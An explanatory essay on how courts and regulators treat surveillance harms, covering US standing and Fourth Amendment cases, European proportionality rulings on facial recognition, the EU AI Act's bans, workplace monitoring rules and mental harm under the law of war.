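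In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court voted 5–4 to reject a suit by activists over Army surveillance. In earlier cases about chilling effects, the state had acted against the people suing, for example by dismissing teachers for their political associations. The activists feared only what the Army might one day do with its files. The majority held that a subjective "chill" is no substitute for a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. It also worried that allowing such suits would leave judges constantly supervising the executive.

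The activists' lawyer had conceded that they were not "cowed and chilled" and were suing on behalf of millions of less courageous Americans. The test is hard to pass because anyone bold enough to sue the Army is poor evidence of a chilling effect, while people who have gone quiet are unlikely to sue. In dissent, Justice William Douglas argued that the strong should be able to speak for the timid. If people had to lose a job or a reputation before they could sue, he wrote, courts would review almost no surveillance.

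Lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers challenged a 2008 law on intercepting foreigners' calls and emails. They believed some of their contacts abroad were likely targets. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court (2013) held by five votes to four that they had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending".

The majority listed five things that would have to happen before the law harmed the plaintiffs. The government would have to target their contacts, use this law rather than another power, get approval from a secret court and succeed in intercepting a call, and the plaintiffs would have to be on that call. Some plaintiffs had stopped discussing certain matters by phone or email, and said they would have to travel to talk in person. The majority called these burdens self-inflicted. On that reasoning,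 behaviour that researchers count as evidence of a chilling effect doesn't help the affected person's case in court.

Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that interception was very likely. The government had already intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one lawyer's client, and in 2011 the secret court approved every application that the government did not withdraw.

A long list of conditions can make interception seem less likely than it is. Suppose each of the five steps has a 50% chance of happening for any one call. The government would then have about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of intercepting that call. If calls were independent, a lawyer who made 100 of them would have a 96% chance of having at least one intercepted. The real figure would be lower, because a decision to target one client affects every call to him. Even so, Breyer seems right that someone who regularly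 calls suspected terrorists' families faces more than a speculative risk.

### Baltimore's planes and the Fourth Amendment

People can avoid having to prove fear by relying on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. From May to October 2020, a contractor flew camera planes over Baltimore for the police. The planes photographed about 90% of the city once a second for an estimated 12 hours a day, weather permitting. Each person appeared as a one-pixel dot. After a shooting, analysts could trace the dots at the scene back to where they had come from and forward to where they went.

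In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held that looking at stored aerial images of people's movements around Baltimore was a search and that police needed a warrant. The trial judge had thought the surveillance harmless because people appeared as anonymous dots and the planes didn't fly at night. The appeals court found that police could still work out who the dots were, since most people go home at night. It accepted that police may watch someone make a single trip, but before this technology they could never have followed everyone for weeks. The court reasoned that 45 days of stored movements would show who goes to a particular church, clinic or political meeting.

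To support its claim that people could be identified, the court cited a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four random locations were enough to single out 95% of them. That figure probably overstates how easily analysts could identify a dot, because phone records track the same device for months, while the planes lost track of everyone at sunset. The court was more persuasive when it pointed out that police who track a dot to a house can start again from that house the next morning.

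The plaintiffs, including an activist who visits the scenes of shootings, did not have to prove that the planes had frightened them or changed what they did, or even that they appeared in the stored pictures. The court was protecting a kind of privacy that people can lose without feeling any effect.

The judges split eight to seven, and one dissenter called the majority opinion "the most stunning example of judicial overreach" he had seen in 31 years, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*. The main dissent criticised the majority for ignoring Baltimore's murder rate. Chief Judge Roger Gregory answered that the city already spent more per person on policing than almost any comparable city, and that residents shouldn't have to give up constitutional rights to be protected. Neither side had good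 evidence of how the planes affected residents' wellbeing.

### Number-plate cameras in 2026

American judges now disagree about whether the same reasoning covers cameras that read number plates. In Norfolk, Virginia, such cameras photographed one resident's car 475 times in four and a half months and another's 325 times, according to WHRO (2026). The two drivers called it "creepy", but their legal argument was about what police could piece together from the pictures. A federal judge ruled for the city in January 2026 because the cameras did not capture all of people's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which had ruled against Baltimore's planes.

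In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended protection for location data in *Chatrie v. United States*. It held that police carried out a search when they obtained a suspect's phone location data from Google, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the case concerned only a few hours of data.

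Two federal judges then reached opposite conclusions about plate readers. In October, a judge in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a deputy who had looked up a month of one car's movements, apparently because the car had a California plate. The records included more than 50 sightings, and she called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that a judge in Alabama rejected her reasoning in November and held that drivers on public roads can't expect their movements to be private. Two weeks earlier, *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) had argued that recent cases indicate the cameras are unconstitutional.

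A warrant rule would help with the republican worry about officials who can search as they please. It would do less for someone who dislikes being recorded, because the cameras could keep running and police would need a judge's approval only to view the footage.

### The European proportionality test

In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases from 46 countries, held that a law allowing secret wiretaps is a "menace" that interferes with the rights of everyone it could cover, even those who can't prove that anyone listened. The US Supreme Court had rejected much the same argument six years earlier. The European court still upheld the German law because it found the interference justified.

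*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) shows how judges decide whether these harms count. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, apparently identified him with facial recognition, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

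| Step | Answer in Glukhin's case |
|---|---|
| Did the state interfere with a right? | Yes, by processing his facial data and using it to find and convict him |
| Did clear law allow it, with safeguards against abuse? | The judges strongly doubted it, but went on to the later steps |
| Did it have a legitimate aim? | They assumed that the aim was to prevent crime |
| Was it necessary in a democratic society? | No, because he had protested peacefully and his offence was minor |

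At the last step, judges ask whether there was a pressing need, whether the state's reasons were good enough, and whether the method was proportionate to the aim. The court held that live facial recognition needs the strongest justification. It also counted the chilling effect, reasoning that people may avoid peaceful protests if police use cameras to identify and arrest those who attend. It did not require proof that attendance had fallen. The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 for non-financial harm, which includes distress.

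This approach lets judges protect people before anyone has done a study, but it leaves them to decide how much weight the chilling effect deserves. The facts in *Glukhin* were also extreme, so the ruling gives less guidance on a camera outside a railway station that is used to look for rapists.

### British courts and small harms

British judges apply the same test. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, mainly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also faulted the force's impact assessment and its checks for bias.

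But the court did not think the scanning was disproportionate. It treated the effect on Ed Bridges, the man who sued, as negligible, and held that a negligible effect doesn't gain weight because many other people experience it too. This is close to Scanlon's objection to adding up tiny losses. The same reasoning would remove the largest harm from the Eastmere calculation, the combined tiny losses of most residents. A British court could therefore find the cameras proportionate even if a Treasury official using the same figures found that they did more harm than good.

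In April 2026, the High Court dismissed Shaun Thompson's challenge, leaving the Metropolitan Police free to continue using live facial recognition. At the time, no statute dealt specifically with it, so police relied on their general powers, along with data protection law, human rights law and their own policies. The Home Office consulted on a dedicated legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026. Its proposals included ways to judge how seriously each use of the technology interferes with people's rights.

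### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act (2024) bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and since that August regulators have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Under the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, a call centre can't use software to judge from an agent's voice whether she is bored. The ban doesn't cover a camera that detects a lorry driver nodding off, because the Act treats tiredness as a physical state rather than an emotion. It also doesn't cover a language model that scans emails for resentment, because the European Commission's guidelines don't count ordinary text as biometric data. Other laws may still restrict such scanning, which is one of the cheapest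 ways to monitor how a whole workforce feels.

The Act also bans police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric data. Police may still do so to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law allowing these uses, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each one in advance. A police scan of Croydon High Street for everyone who had broken court conditions would probably not meet these requirements.

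In the Act's preamble, legislators explained that such systems can create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from assembling. They counted both distress and chilled behaviour when they decided what to ban. The ban doesn't cover searches of stored images, although the largest ethnic differences in British tests came from software for that purpose. The Act treats such searches as high-risk and sets separate duties for them, as it does for AI that monitors and evaluates workers. Under the Act as passed, these duties would start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

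### Do impact assessments ask about distress?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess any data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, including large-scale monitoring of public places. The organisation must describe the system, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and say how it will reduce those risks. A separate EU directive places a similar duty on police.

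Distress and chilled behaviour both fit within those risks, because the GDPR's preamble mentions non-material damage and free assembly is one of the freedoms at stake. But the rules don't include a mandatory question about either harm, and they don't require anyone to measure them. A city could write that cameras might discourage protest, promise to put up signs, and never count how many people attend a march. It must seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate".

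The AI Act also requires public bodies and some private ones to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect and the specific harms it could cause. Most private employers are exempt, so a warehouse like Amazon's would need the GDPR assessment but not this one.

The EU's directive on platform work comes closest to covering distress. It requires delivery apps and similar companies to evaluate the psychosocial risks of automated monitoring, and forbids them to use it in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their mental health. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive gives no such specific protection to warehouse staff with ordinary contracts, even though employers can use scanners to control their pace just as closely.

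Colorado's privacy rules are more explicit than the GDPR. They list anxiety, embarrassment, fear, and harm to speech and association among the risks a company may consider, but the list is optional. The rules cover companies' dealings with consumers, not police cameras or employers' monitoring of staff.

### Monitoring rules for American workplaces

New York and Connecticut require employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring beforehand. The surveys in Canada suggest that openness is associated with more trust, but a notice doesn't limit what an employer collects or how it uses the data. California's warehouse law requires large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and also bars quotas that interfere with required breaks or with health and safety rules, according to the California Labor Lab. Since the evidence on injuries points to the pace of work, limits on quotas may prevent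 injuries better than a notice would.

GAO found that in 2025 federal agencies either had rescinded their guidance on digital surveillance or were reviewing whether it fitted the Trump administration's priorities. The National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise, withdrew a 2022 memo warning that surveillance could interfere with that right. The Labor Department removed its advice on AI monitoring from its website, according to MeriTalk. By July 2025, the public comments the White House had collected on stress and other effects of monitoring were no longer on its website.

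Workers can still file complaints under the same statutes, because the guidance wasn't law. But without it, employers have lost a warning about what might violate those statutes. Agencies also don't record which cases involve digital surveillance, so it would be hard to tell whether complaints about it rise.

In August 2026, the California Labor Lab proposed that employers assess workers' mental health before and after introducing monitoring, with workers taking part. This would fill a gap, but many firms are too small to do it alone. If monitoring raises stress by a fifth of a standard deviation, about what the pooled studies imply, an employer would need to survey about 200 workers twice to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. This assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each worker's two scores. An employer with 50 packers would probably miss the rise and could then present the result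 as proof of safety. An employer that surveyed workers in August and again during the Christmas rush might find a rise that the software didn't cause. A regulator could avoid both problems by pooling results from many firms and comparing them with results from sites that hadn't yet switched on the software.

The Lab would also ban continuous monitoring because it says non-stop tracking is strongly linked to poor mental health. The evidence is mixed. Hertel-Fernandez found much more unsafe work among people whose productivity was monitored all the time, but Ravid and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis found a link with stress regardless of the kind of monitoring. The evidence better supports a ban on using the data to discipline people or speed them up.

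### Mental harm in war

An attack in war is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This proportionality rule appears in Article 51 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the rule as customary law.

Lawyers disagree about whether "injury to civilians" includes mental injury. Suppose a commander expects a strike to kill two civilians and leave 30 of their neighbours with PTSD. The commander weighs the two deaths against the military advantage in either case, but weighs the 30 cases of PTSD only if serious mental illness counts as injury.

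The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich argued in 2014 that mental harm should count, partly because medicine now recognises it as real injury. However, the protocol mentions "mental health" in its rules on the treatment of prisoners but not in the proportionality rule, and commanders would find it hard to predict who will fall ill. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations, excludes ordinary stress and fear but treats severe mental suffering as comparable to injury. That seems the most workable reading, since every attack causes some fear and a rule that counted all of it would be hard to apply.

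Even the broadest reading of the proportionality rule would leave out most of the harm from surveillance, because the rule applies only to attacks, which the protocol defines as acts of violence. A drone that circles over a village for a year without firing never triggers the rule. If it does fire, the commander weighs only the harm expected from that strike, not the sleepless nights villagers had during the year before it. The protocol also requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Some lawyers think this duty covers surveillance flights, but it sets no limit on how much fear the flights may cause.

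Article 51 separately bans acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied this ban to General Stanislav Galić, whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. It held that prosecutors had to prove an intention to terrorise, but not that anyone was terrified. So a drone crew that frightens a whole district while looking for one militant doesn't break the ban, even if the crew knows about the fear. The attacks on civilians in Kherson, where a UN commission described a climate of terror, fit the ban much better.
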